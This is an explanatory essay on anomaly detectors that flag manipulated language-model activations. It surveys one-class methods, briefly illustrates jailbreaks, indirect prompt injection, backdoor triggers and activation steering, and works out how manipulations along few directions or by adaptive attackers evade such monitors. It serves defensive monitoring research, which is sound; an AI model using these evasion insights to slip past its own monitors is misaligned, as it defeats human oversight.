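# Do learned boundaries of normal activations generalize to unseen manipulation of language models?

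## What is a boundary of normal activations, and what is it meant to catch?

A one-class detector for a language model learns what the model's activations look like on ordinary inputs and raises an alarm when a new input produces something different. Engineers have long used such detectors to find failing machines and fraudulent payments, where normal examples are plentiful and bad ones are rare or unknown. Because the detector can be built without examples of attacks, it might catch attacks on language models that nobody has seen yet. Whether it does depends on where it sets the boundary around normal activations and whether attacks produce activations outside it.

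### Tokens, layers and activations

A tokenizer first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model then passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a vector (a list of numbers) called an activation for every token. Much of this research uses open models with about 8 billion parameters, in which each activation contains around 4,000 numbers. A 20-token prompt in a model with 32 layers therefore produces 640 activations, or about 2.6 million numbers.

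Detectors usually read only a small part of a model's activations, most commonly the activation of the prompt's last token. Each token's activation can draw only on that token and those before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole prompt. *GUARD-SLM* (2026), a jailbreak defence for small language models, treats this vector as the model's internal state just before it starts to answer. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reads the same token at every layer and calls it a compact summary of the prompt's meaning. "Summary" slightly overstates it, because the model computes this vector to predict the next token, and that task doesn't require keeping everything a security monitor would need.

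Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, instead use the activation vector at the last token of the response. The model has by then processed the request and answered it, so the vector can reflect a bad answer as well as an odd question. However, the method can flag a problem only after the reply has been generated. They also chose middle or later layers (layer 25 in Llama 3 8B, for instance), reasoning that features relevant to safety have formed by that depth but the representation has not yet narrowed towards the choice of the next word.

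Once the designers have chosen a vector, they need a rule that gives each activation a score, with higher scores for stranger activations. A typical score is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the benign mean, scaled by the benign data's spread in each direction. They also need a threshold. Zhang and colleagues set theirs in the usual way, by scoring benign examples, choosing a tolerable false alarm rate, and placing the threshold so that this fraction of the benign scores falls above it. With 1,000 benign prompts and a tolerated rate of 5%, 50 of the prompts score above the threshold. If s(a) is the score of activation a and τ is the threshold, the benign region is every a with s(a) ≤ τ, and the boundary is the surface where s(a) = τ.

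This construction deliberately leaves some ordinary requests in the benign data outside the boundary. It also defines the boundary without reference to harm.

### The kinds of manipulation

Manipulation is any deliberate change to a model's behaviour, and its kinds differ in what the attacker gets to touch.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to get around the restrictions on a model's outputs. In a harmless example, an AI reading tutor is told never to reveal how a novel ends, but a pupil gets the ending by asking it to play a librarian reading the last chapter aloud.

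A prompt injection works because an application combines untrusted text with instructions from someone with more authority, such as the application's designer. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text somewhere the model will read it. Suppose an attacker adds a line in white type to a recipe page, instructing AI assistants to end every summary with a limerick. A user who makes an ordinary request for a summary of the recipe then gets a limerick too.

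An attacker who can tamper with a model's training can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) built a harmless version by training models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contains a name like Alice and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contains a name like Bob. They point out that work on backdoors usually assumes the trigger is a rare code word or pattern, and that anomaly detection doesn't need this assumption.

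Finally, someone with access to the running model can edit its activations directly, for example by adding a fixed vector at one layer to make every answer about the weather cheerful. This changes neither the prompt nor the model's weights.

A filter that reads only text has a fair chance of catching a jailbreak full of strange characters, a much smaller chance of catching a trigger as common as a first name, and no chance of catching an edit that doesn't change the text it reads. The case for looking at activations is that all of these manipulations must change what the model computes in order to change what it does.

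### Fitting a detector without attacks

The obvious way to use activations is to train a supervised probe, a small classifier that learns from both benign and malicious examples. *GUARD-SLM* runs benign prompts and jailbreaks through the model, labels the last-token activations 0 and 1, trains a classifier on them, and keeps the layer where it classifies best.

We can picture benign activations as a cluster of dots on a sheet of paper, with the known attacks off to the right. A simple probe draws a vertical line between the two groups, so it misses a new kind of attack that lands to the left of the benign cluster. A one-class method is meant to catch such attacks by drawing a loop around the benign cluster and flagging anything outside it, on any side. This picture favors the one-class method, because a new attack could just as well land inside the loop and because activations have thousands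 of dimensions rather than two.

Chen and colleagues list the ways labelled attacks fall short in practice: new jailbreaks keep appearing, models show harmful behaviours that nobody had labelled, and inputs arrive from unfamiliar domains. Safe examples are much easier to collect, and the team pooled about 206,000 per model. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, argue that the missing labels make the problem distinctive. The designer has trusted inputs, on which the model's behaviour is assumed to be normal, and perhaps some untrusted ones, but doesn't know which of the untrusted inputs are anomalous. With those labels, this would be an ordinary supervised learning problem.

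In practice, "no attack data" can mean several things. Zhang and colleagues' anomaly detector is trained only on benign examples, with no jailbreaks. But it scores how each prompt ranks against a stored bank of 800 benign and 800 openly malicious prompts, so it still uses some information about malicious prompts.

### Two measures, and how they come apart

Researchers mostly report two numbers. The first, AUROC, is the probability that a random manipulated example scores as more anomalous than a random benign one. It equals the area under the curve that plots the share of attacks caught against the share of benign inputs flagged as the threshold varies. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and anything below 0.5 means that benign examples tend to score as more anomalous than attacks. The second is the detection rate at 5% false alarms, which is the share of manipulated examples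 caught when the threshold flags 5% of benign ones.

Ten examples show how AUROC differs from the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm limit. Suppose five benign prompts score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, and five manipulated ones score 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10. The manipulated prompt scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88. With only five benign prompts, a 5% limit allows no false alarms, so the detector can flag only scores above 8. It catches the prompts that scored 9 and 10, a detection rate of 40%. Allowing one false alarm would raise the rate to 100%. The benign prompt that scored 8 therefore lowers the AUROC from 1 to 0.88, but lowers the detection rate under the 5% limit from 100% to 40%.

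Real results show the same gap. On Llama 3 8B, the best one-class method that Chen and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.937, averaged over three kinds of unsafe content, close to the 0.972 of a supervised probe trained on unsafe examples. But at a 5% false alarm rate, the one-class method caught 45.7% of the unsafe cases, while the probe caught 90.5%.

Even the detection rate makes a monitor look better than it is when attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 requests are manipulated, a detector that catches half of the attacks with a 5% false alarm rate raises about 505 alarms, of which 5 are real.

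### Two origins in 2022

Bai and colleagues (2022) describe an early use of the method on a chat assistant in a short section of *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The paper is mainly about training with human ratings, for which they had collected one set of conversations in which people wanted help and another in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. They noted that a developer could avoid harm by answering only an approved list of queries or by blocking known types of bad request. They instead measured how far a prompt differed from the helpful kind. They took one activation vector per prompt from a single layer, fitted the mean and spread of the vectors from the helpfulness data alone, and scored new prompts with a variant of the Mahalanobis distance.

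Without seeing any harmful examples, the best detector reached an AUROC of about 0.85, using the middle layers of a model with 52 billion parameters. Ten harmful examples raised the AUROC for that model to 0.94. With the same ten examples, a model with 13 million parameters reached 0.86, about the same as the model 4,000 times its size had reached without them. A few relevant attacks are therefore well worth using when they are available. But the ten examples came from the same collection as the test prompts, so the gain doesn't show how well a detector would catch unfamiliar kinds of attack.

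The experiment also tested something slightly different from manipulation. The detector had to tell two collections of prompts apart, and a plainly stated harmful request is not a jailbreak. Bai and colleagues saw the breadth of their approach as its advantage, since harmful prompts are only one kind of unhelpful prompt, but acknowledged that it performed worse on harmful prompts in particular. Johnston and colleagues tried Bai and colleagues' variant of the Mahalanobis distance in preliminary experiments, but dropped it because the plain version did better.

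The other origin is more ambitious. In November 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information that a model has but may not include in its output.) His example is a diamond in a vault watched by cameras, with a model that predicts what the cameras will show. The model may predict the same picture of the diamond for either of two reasons, because the diamond will still be there or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras.

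Christiano's plan starts from a set of cases in which the diamond really stayed in place. Researchers look for an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, of why the model predicts a diamond in those cases. They then check whether that explanation also accounts for the model's prediction in a new case, and flag the case if it does not. He saw backdoors as the cleanest test, since a backdoored model has two distinct mechanisms by construction and it is easy to tell whether a detector has worked. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Christiano's collaborator Mark Xu, described the attraction as the prospect of detecting bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like.

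Christiano wrote that no adequate notion of "explanation" existed yet, and that finding explanations might be impossible even with one. Jenner and colleagues likewise report that "anomalous mechanism" has no accepted definition. Most experiments therefore use a measurable substitute, which is whether the activation lies in an unusual position. Attempts to get closer to mechanisms have so far helped little. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes detectors built on estimates of how changes inside the model would affect its output. None consistently beat simpler detectors that use only activations.

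### Three questions in one

Unusual activations are a proxy for an unusual reason behind the model's behavior, and this proxy can fail in both directions. Christiano observed that a model might behave anomalously on innocuous inputs, or normally on outliers. Whether learned boundaries generalize to unseen manipulation therefore involves three questions.

Johnston and colleagues hypothesize that anomalous behaviour shows up as a statistical outlier among the model's normal computations. But activations also vary with the topic, length and style of the prompt. If a manipulation changes them less than a change of topic does, the manipulated activation can stay inside the benign region. The detection rate therefore depends on how much a manipulation changes activations compared with ordinary differences between prompts.

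Unusual processing often isn't the result of manipulation. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) distinguish judging whether a conversation is safe from judging whether it resembles anything in the training data. To see how much the two judgments differ, they included 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili, which are unfamiliar to the detector. Zhang and colleagues worry about harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as someone asking how to make a bomb-shaped cake or a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. Feng and colleagues suggest that developers can add unusual but benign examples to the training data so that they are no longer unfamiliar.

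Either answer could fail against an attacker who adapts, because someone who can compute the detector's score can search for a manipulation that works and also scores low. Christiano proposed a demanding version of this contest for backdoors, in which the defender must commit to a detection method before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor. He said that reliable wins for the defender would be meaningful evidence. Developers can reduce false alarms by adding harmless oddities to the benign data, but each addition can enlarge the region the detector accepts and give an attacker more room to evade it.

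## How do the main methods draw the boundary?

One-class methods assume different shapes for benign data, so two methods fitted to the same data can classify a new activation differently.

Suppose an activation contains two numbers rather than 4,000. The benign activations have a mean of (0, 0), a standard deviation of 2 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the second, and no correlation between the two. The outermost benign examples lie at (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the rest lie inside the diamond with those corners. For two new activations, A = (3, 0) and B = (0, 2), the Euclidean distances from the mean are 3 and 2, so A is more unusual by this measure. That seems wrong, because benign examples reach as far as 4 in A's direction but only 1 in B's.

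### Distance from the mean

The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each deviation against the benign spread in the same direction. Fitting it means computing the mean μ of the benign activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the degree to which each pair of coordinates varies together. The score of an activation a is

D(a) = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).

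When the coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula divides each coordinate's deviation by its standard deviation, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. A scores 3/2 = 1.5 and B scores 2/0.5 = 4, so B now scores higher than A. The benign region is an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in more dimensions. With a threshold of 2, the ellipse passes through all four corners of the diamond, so it includes every benign example and A but excludes B.

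Correlations between coordinates tilt the ellipse, so when two coordinates nearly always rise and fall together, an activation with one high and the other low gets a large distance, even though each value is ordinary by itself.

A model with 4,096 numbers per activation has a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the inverse gives very large weight to any direction in which the benign data barely vary. Chen and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the diagonal before inverting the matrix, so that the variance in every direction is at least that constant.

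*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that this score is equivalent to fitting a multivariate Gaussian, the bell curve in many dimensions. The negative log of the Gaussian density is D(a)²/2 plus a constant, so it ranks activations in the same order as D(a). The method therefore assumes that benign data form a single cloud around a centre.

An assistant's ordinary traffic may instead form several clusters, such as code, recipes and poetry. Suppose half of the benign activations are centred on (−3, 0) and half on (3, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each cluster. The overall mean is (0, 0), so a new activation there has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the most normal score possible, even though it is six standard deviations from the centre of either cluster and has no benign examples near it.

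A Gaussian mixture handles this case by adding several weighted Gaussians together. Its density is p(a) = Σₖ πₖ N(a; μₖ, Σₖ), where N is the Gaussian density and πₖ, μₖ and Σₖ are the weight, mean and covariance of cluster k. The score is −log p(a). The usual fitting procedure, expectation-maximization, starts from a guess. It then alternates between estimating how likely each cluster is to have produced each example and using those estimates to recompute the clusters' means, covariances and weights. The resulting benign region can have several separate parts.

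Using more clusters can fit the data more closely, but it leaves fewer examples to fit each cluster. Chen and colleagues tried between 3 and 100 clusters. They ignored correlations between coordinates within a cluster, so each cluster needed one variance per coordinate instead of a full covariance matrix.

Their own detector, which reached an AUROC of 0.937 on Llama 3 8B, also uses clusters, but it first uses a sparse autoencoder to convert each activation into 16,384 features, most of them zero. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the benign examples into 50 to 200 groups, depending on the model. The detector keeps only the features that are active most often across the benign data. Its score is the sum of the absolute differences, on those features, between the new activation and the centre of the nearest group. A manipulation that changes only the discarded features can therefore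 alter the score only by changing which centre is nearest.

### Balls and planes

A density model estimates how common activations are everywhere, but a detector needs only one contour around the normal ones. One-class support vector machines (one-class SVMs) and SVDD fit that contour directly. *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, 1999) framed the task as finding a simple region such that the probability of a new point from the same source falling outside it is at most a chosen value, ν.

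SVDD looks for the smallest ball that holds most of the benign data. It chooses a centre c, a radius R and a slack ξᵢ for each of the n benign examples so as to

minimize R² + (1/νn) Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to ‖aᵢ − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The slack is the amount by which an example's squared distance from the centre exceeds R², and it is zero for examples inside the ball. If R² shrinks slightly while the centre stays fixed, the first term falls by that amount, but each example outside the ball adds 1/(νn) times that amount to the objective because its slack grows. These changes cancel when νn examples lie outside, so setting ν to 0.05 leaves about 5% of the training examples outside the ball.

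In the two-dimensional example, a ball that encloses all the benign data has its centre at (0, 0) and a radius of 4, so both A and B lie inside. Allowing some slack doesn't help, because a ball around the mean excludes B only if its radius is below 2, and then it excludes A too. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting would solve the problem here, because a ball in the rescaled coordinates is the Mahalanobis ellipse in the original ones.

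The ball should be small because a huge one would raise no false alarms but also catch no anomalies. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* derives this preference from the assumption that anomalies are equally likely to appear anywhere in the space, so a smaller region contains fewer of them. This assumption is doubtful for attacks on language models, because the activations they cause may well lie close to benign ones, in which case even a small region can contain many attacks.

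A ball is also a rigid shape, so both SVDD and the one-class SVM usually map each activation a to a point φ(a) in another space, where a simple boundary corresponds to a flexible one in the original space. They don't need to compute φ(a), only a kernel k(a, b), which equals the inner product of φ(a) and φ(b). The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−γ‖a − b‖²), a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical activations and approaches 0 as they move apart.

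The number γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. For two activations at a distance of 2, the similarity is 0.96 when γ is 0.01 but 0.02 when γ is 1. A small γ produces one smooth region around all the benign data, while a very large γ produces a separate region around each example.

The one-class SVM uses a plane instead of a ball. In the mapped space it separates the benign data from the origin by the widest possible margin:

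minimize ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to w·φ(aᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here w is the direction perpendicular to the plane and ρ sets the plane's position. The detector flags an activation when w·φ(a) < ρ. With a Gaussian kernel, w·φ(a) is a weighted sum of the new activation's similarities to some of the benign examples, which are called support vectors. An activation unlike any of them gets a value near zero and falls on the origin's side of the plane, so the origin is a sensible reference point.

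Ball and plane coincide whenever k(a, a) is the same for every activation. Expanding the squared distance in SVDD gives

‖φ(a) − c‖² = k(a, a) − 2c·φ(a) + ‖c‖².

If the first term, k(a, a), is constant, only the middle term varies between activations, so an upper limit on the distance from c is the same as a lower limit on c·φ(a), which is the one-class SVM's plane. The Gaussian kernel meets this condition because k(a, a) is always 1, but a linear kernel, which uses the activations unmapped, does not. With a linear kernel the plane can fail badly, as in the example, where the benign mean lies at the origin and so no line can separate the benign data from the origin.

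Chen and colleagues chose γ and ν by trying several values for each model and keeping those with the best AUROC. Computing AUROC requires unsafe examples as well as safe ones, so the choice of settings used some information about attacks, even though the fit used only safe data. They chose the settings of the other one-class methods in the same way.

Pan (2026), in *Conversational Context Classification*, used a one-class SVM to check whether a conversation stays on topic. Pan fitted it to the activations of two 3-billion-parameter models on 20 statements about a topic such as machine learning, then tested whether it could tell further questions on the topic from unrelated ones, such as a request for a margarita recipe. It separated them well at some layers and less well at others. The test set had only 20 examples, so one mistake changes the accuracy by five percentage points, and Pan tuned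 the threshold on another 20 that included labelled off-topic questions. A jailbreak can also be much closer to an ordinary request than a margarita recipe is to machine learning.

### Learned maps and their collapse

Deep SVDD replaces the fixed kernel with a neural network φ that learns its own map. A common version fixes a centre c and trains the network to

minimize (1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(aᵢ) − c‖²,

usually with a penalty on large weights. The score of a new activation is its squared distance from c after mapping. The benign region is a ball in the network's output space, but in the original space it can take almost any shape.

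The network can minimize this objective perfectly by mapping every input to c, which makes it useless for detection. A single layer that computes Wa + b does this when all the weights in W are zero and b equals c. The loss is then zero, and so is the score of every activation, benign or manipulated. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes this collapse as a hypersphere whose radius has shrunk to zero. It also notes that Deep SVDD estimates the centre and radius by rules of thumb instead of training them with the network, so the boundary can be inaccurate even without a collapse.

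Designers can help prevent the collapse by omitting the constant b and avoiding activation functions that level off, since a unit stuck at its maximum acts as a constant. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) instead adds a training term based on injected noise, which makes these restrictions unnecessary. Other remedies require the network to reconstruct its input or penalize outputs that vary too little.

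Chen and colleagues first trained the network to reconstruct activations, then to bring safe ones close to the centre. Even so, Deep SVDD ranked safe and unsafe examples no better than chance on most of their models. This may be because the objective rewards the network for discarding whatever varies among benign inputs, including features that would have exposed an attack. CVDD, a related method, uses several centres and adds a penalty that keeps them pointing in different directions, so the network doesn't have to squeeze all benign data towards one point.

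Another way to prevent collapse is to use a pretrained network and leave it unchanged. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) does this in HyPE, a detector for models that handle both images and text. A frozen text encoder places each prompt in hyperbolic space, a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with distance from the origin. HyPE fixes the centre at the origin and learns only the radius, from benign prompts alone.

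With the centre fixed at the origin, fitting HyPE only requires setting the radius to a quantile of the benign prompts' distances from it. On ViSU, a dataset of paired safe and harmful prompts, HyPE reached an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught. Setting the radius required no harmful prompts, but HyPE measures distances in the space of an encoder, HySAC, that was trained on pairs of safe and unsafe examples.

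### Random cuts and local density

An isolation forest measures how quickly random cuts separate a point from the others, without fitting a density or a surface. To build one tree, the algorithm draws a random sample of benign examples, often 256. It picks a coordinate at random and cuts the sample at a random value between the lowest and highest in that coordinate. It then cuts each part the same way until every example is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. A forest typically contains about 100 trees.

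To score a new activation, the detector follows it down each tree and counts the cuts along its path. Points in crowded regions have long paths and outliers have short ones. The score is

s(a) = 2^(−h(a)/c(m)),

where h(a) is the average path length over all trees and c(m) is the typical path length for a sample of m points, approximately 2 ln(m − 1) + 1.15 − 2(m − 1)/m. For m = 256 this is about 10.2. An activation with an average path of 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one with an average path of 4 scores 0.76. Since each cut involves a single coordinate, the edges of the benign region look like steps parallel to the axes.

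The forest makes cuts only within the range of the benign sample. Any cut in the second coordinate is below 1, so B = (0, 2) always falls on the same side as the benign corner (0, 1). The two points follow the same path down every tree and get the same score, as would a point at (0, 200). The forest can therefore flag B only with a threshold low enough to flag a benign example as well.

The local outlier factor compares a point's surroundings with those of its neighbours. Let d(a, b) be the distance between two points and dₖ(b) the distance from b to its k-th nearest neighbour. The method computes:

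- the reachability distance from a to a neighbour b, which is the larger of d(a, b) and dₖ(b);
- the local density of a, which is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from a to its k nearest neighbours;
- the score of a, which is the average local density of those neighbours divided by the local density of a.

A score near 1 means that the density around a is about the same as the density around its neighbours. For example, a new activation might lie at a distance of 1 from its nearest benign examples. If those examples are typically 0.1 apart, the density around them is 10 times the density around the new activation, which scores about 10. If they are typically 1 apart, it scores about 1. The boundary of the benign region can therefore be closer to a dense cluster than to a sparse one, which is impossible with a single radius.

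The drawback of this method is that the detector must keep the benign data. A pool of 206,000 activations with 4,096 numbers each takes about 1.7 gigabytes per layer at two bytes per number. Johnston and colleagues applied the method to language models, storing every trusted activation at each layer. Their results correlated at 0.97 with those from the Mahalanobis distance, so in their experiments the more flexible boundary succeeded and failed in largely the same cases as the ellipsoid.

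### Convex hulls

The convex hull is the tightest convex region that contains every benign example. An activation a lies inside it if there are weights λᵢ such that

λᵢ ≥ 0, Σᵢ λᵢ = 1 and Σᵢ λᵢ aᵢ = a.

All of these conditions are linear, so they can be checked with a linear programme, which optimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) does this with the first phase of a standard solver. The solver starts with weights that may not reproduce a, then minimizes the total mismatch. If the mismatch reaches zero, the activation is inside the hull.

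In the example, the hull is the diamond. A lies inside it because 7/8 of (4, 0) plus 1/8 of (−4, 0) gives (3, 0). B lies outside because its second coordinate is above 1, no benign example's is, and an average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it. When no such weights exist, some flat surface has all the benign examples on one side and the new activation strictly on the other. For B, one such surface is the line where the second coordinate is just above 1.

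The hull is also stricter than the ellipse. The point (3, 0.5) has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.8, so it lies inside the ellipse with threshold 2 but outside the diamond. The diamond has an area of 8, the ellipse 12.6 and the enclosing ball 50.

Averages are useful if safety consists of limits on linear quantities, such as "this combination of features must stay below 1". If every benign example respects all the limits, then so does every weighted average of them, and the whole hull is safe even if nobody knows what the limits are. This conclusion depends on safety being linear in the activations. If the average of two harmless activations can correspond to something harmful, the hull will contain it.

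The hull also depends heavily on its outermost points. Suppose one attack at (0, 3) is mistakenly included among 1,000 benign examples. The hull expands to include it and now contains B as well. The same mistake barely changes the mean and the standard deviations, so B's Mahalanobis distance falls only from 4 to about 3.9.

Researchers in other fields have used the hull to test whether an input is familiar. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), a review about simulating matter atom by atom, presents it as a way to tell when a model is extrapolating beyond its training data. With thousands of dimensions, however, nearly every new point can fall outside the hull. *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) cites reports that the test images in standard datasets lie entirely outside the hull of the training images, even in a network's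 learned features.

A brief literature search found no direct test of strict hull membership on a language model's benign activations. The closest work was *Stolen Probability* (2020), which studies the vectors a language model uses to represent its output words. The model scores each word by the inner product of that word's vector with the current activation, and this score is always largest at a corner of the word vectors' hull. A word whose vector lies in the interior can therefore never be the most probable next word. This finding concerns the model's vocabulary and has no bearing on whether a prompt is normal.

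### The Safety Polytope

In work on language models, the method most similar to a hull is the Safety Polytope (SaP) from *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025). A polytope is a region bounded by flat faces, called facets, and one can describe it by its corners, as with a hull, or by its facets. In terms of its facets, the diamond in the example is the set of points (x, y) for which x/4 + y, x/4 − y, −x/4 + y and −x/4 − y are all at most 1.

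SaP was inspired by earlier work that built a safe region as the hull of safe demonstrations. That work found the hull's corners with the QuickHull algorithm, whose running time for N points in d dimensions grows roughly as N to the power d/2. The exponent is 2,048 for activations with 4,096 numbers. The linear programme above avoids this running time by testing one activation at a time without constructing the hull. Chen, As and Krause wanted explicit facets, which they hoped would correspond to recognizable safety concerns, so they trained the facets directly.

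An encoder first turns the activation into a vector f of up to 16,384 features, none of them negative. Each facet k has a direction φₖ and a threshold ξₖ, and the safe region is every f with φₖ·f ≤ ξₖ for all k. Training minimizes

Σ over safe examples and all facets of max(0, κ + φₖ·f − ξₖ) + Σ over unsafe examples of max(0, κ − φ_z·f + ξ_z),

together with penalties that keep the features sparse and the facet directions small. The first sum pushes every safe example inside all the facets by a margin κ. The second pushes each unsafe example outside one facet, z, which is normally the one it already violates most. The algorithm reassigns some unsafe examples at random so that a few facets don't end up doing all the work.

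SaP needs unsafe examples for the second sum, so it is not a one-class method. For their jailbreak experiments, Chen, As and Krause collected activations from the three most effective attacks on each model. Without unsafe examples, training could satisfy the first sum by moving all the facets so far out that the polytope held every possible input. SVDD prevents this by keeping its ball small, whereas SaP relies on known attacks to limit how far out the facets move. Much of SaP's use is in steering activations back inside the polytope as the model generates text.

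The facets are also flat only in the space of encoded features. Because the encoder is nonlinear, the matching region of original activations can be curved or bent, and an average of safe activations may not be safe.

### Setting the threshold

For methods that produce a graded score, the designer sets the threshold τ at a quantile of the benign scores. Suppose 95% of benign activations in the example have a Mahalanobis distance of 1.9 or less. A designer who tolerates a 5% false alarm rate then sets τ = 1.9, which accepts A at 1.5 and flags B at 4.

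The benign examples used to set the threshold should be different from those used to fit the detector. A fitted boundary adapts to its training data, so those examples tend to look more normal than new ones. The hull is the extreme case because it contains every training example. Its false alarm rate on the training data is therefore always zero, even if it would reject every new benign prompt. To make the hull adjustable, a designer can use distance from it as a score and set a threshold with held-out examples.

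The number of held-out examples matters too. With 100 of them and a 5% target, the threshold depends on the few highest scores, and the actual false alarm rate typically misses the target by about two percentage points. With 10,000, it typically misses by about 0.2 points. Chen and colleagues held out a fifth of their safe data, but they chose the threshold from the test results, measuring the detection rate at the point where 5% of the safe test examples were flagged. That is a fair way to compare methods, but a deployed detector needs a fixed threshold before the traffic arrives.

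A threshold doesn't carry over from one model to another. For the sparse autoencoder method, the threshold that flags 5% of safe examples was 18.9 on Gemma 4 26B and 2,094 on GPT-oss 20B. Even within one model, a single threshold can flag some kinds of benign input far more often than others. On Llama 3 8B, Chen and colleagues looked at the 98 clusters with at least ten safe examples. The threshold that flagged 5% of safe examples overall flagged none in 71 of those clusters and more than half in 7 others.

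## What does high dimension do to the boundary?

The worked example's two-number activations are misleading about distance from the mean. In two dimensions, most benign points lie fairly close to their mean, so a point far from it in any direction stands out. But almost no benign point lies near the mean in 4,096 dimensions, and small deviations in all the other directions can mask a large deviation in one.

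The easiest case to calculate is one where benign activations follow a Gaussian distribution and the designer knows its mean and covariance exactly. The designer can then whiten the activations, which means rotating and rescaling the space until every direction has variance 1 and no two directions vary together. After whitening, the Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary distance from the mean.

### A thin shell

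In whitened coordinates z₁, …, z_d, the squared distance from the mean is

D² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d².

Each term has an average of 1 and a variance of 2, and the terms are independent, so D² has an average of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). With two dimensions, both figures are 2, and benign points range from very near the mean to well away from it. With 4,096 dimensions, the average is 4,096 and the standard deviation is about 90.5, only 2% of the average. The square root of 4,096 is 64, so nearly every benign point lies at a distance of 64 from the mean, give or take 1 or 2. The points form a thin shell around the mean, an effect called concentration of measure.

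The Gaussian density is still highest at the mean, but the region around the mean has almost no volume, so very few points fall there. A similar fact holds for a ball. An exercise in *High-Dimensional Probability* (Vershynin, 2025) is to prove that more than 99% of the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 lies within 5/n of its surface. Shrinking the radius by 5/n multiplies the volume by (1 − 5/n)ⁿ, which is about 0.7% for large n. In 4,096 dimensions, 5/n is about 0.12% of the radius.

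The inside of the shell is therefore almost empty, yet a Mahalanobis detector accepts all of it. An activation exactly at the mean gets a score of zero, although fewer than one benign example in ten million comes within a distance of 60 from the mean. To flag activations that are unusually close to the mean, a detector needs a lower threshold as well as an upper one.

### How a shift gets lost

A manipulation that moves an activation by δ standard deviations along a single direction adds δ² to the squared distance on average. In 4,096 dimensions, the threshold that flags 5% of benign activations is about 4,246, or 150 above the benign average. The detector therefore catches the manipulation half the time only if δ² is about 150, or δ is about 12. In 20 dimensions, a δ of about 3.5 is enough.

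A supervised probe that has already learned the direction of a shift can measure activations along that direction alone. It flags any activation more than 1.6 standard deviations along it, so it flags a shift of 1.6 standard deviations half the time.

| Detector, at 5% false alarms | Shift it flags half the time (standard deviations) | Share of 3-standard-deviation shifts it flags |
|---|---|---|
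| Probe that knows the direction | 1.6 | 91% |
| Mahalanobis, 20 dimensions | 3.5 | 36% |
| Mahalanobis, 100 dimensions | 5.0 | 16% |
| Mahalanobis, 4,096 dimensions | 12.3 | 6% |

In the last row, the detector is barely better than one that flags 5% of inputs at random. The score still includes the shift, but it also includes random variation from 4,095 directions unrelated to the shift. For large d, the required shift is roughly 1.5 times the fourth root of d, so it doubles whenever the number of dimensions grows sixteenfold.

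High dimension helps, however, when a manipulation spreads its effect across many coordinates. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations in every one of 4,096 coordinates adds 164 to the squared distance, so the detector flags it more than half the time, even though no single coordinate looks unusual. If a manipulation instead increases all deviations from the mean by 5%, the detector flags 10% of the resulting activations in 20 dimensions and more than 99% in 4,096, because the benign shell is so thin. Dilution is a problem only for manipulations that act along a few directions, but someone fitting a one-class detector can't know in advance whether a manipulation will be of that kind.

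### Distances that no longer discriminate

Methods that compare an activation with individual benign examples, such as the local outlier factor, have a related difficulty. In the whitened Gaussian case, benign activations are all nearly the same distance apart, about √(2d), or 90.5 at 4,096 dimensions. If the detector stores 10,000 benign examples, the nearest one to a new benign activation is about 87 away and the farthest about 94. In two dimensions, the farthest would typically be hundreds of times as far away as the nearest.

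Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a general version of this. They took a fixed number of data points and a query point, and divided each distance (or some fixed power of it) by its average. If the variance of that ratio goes to zero as the dimension grows, the smallest and largest distances both converge to the average, so the farthest point is hardly farther away than the nearest. The coordinates need not be independent or have the same distribution. In their simulations, near and far points could become hard to tell apart by distance with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

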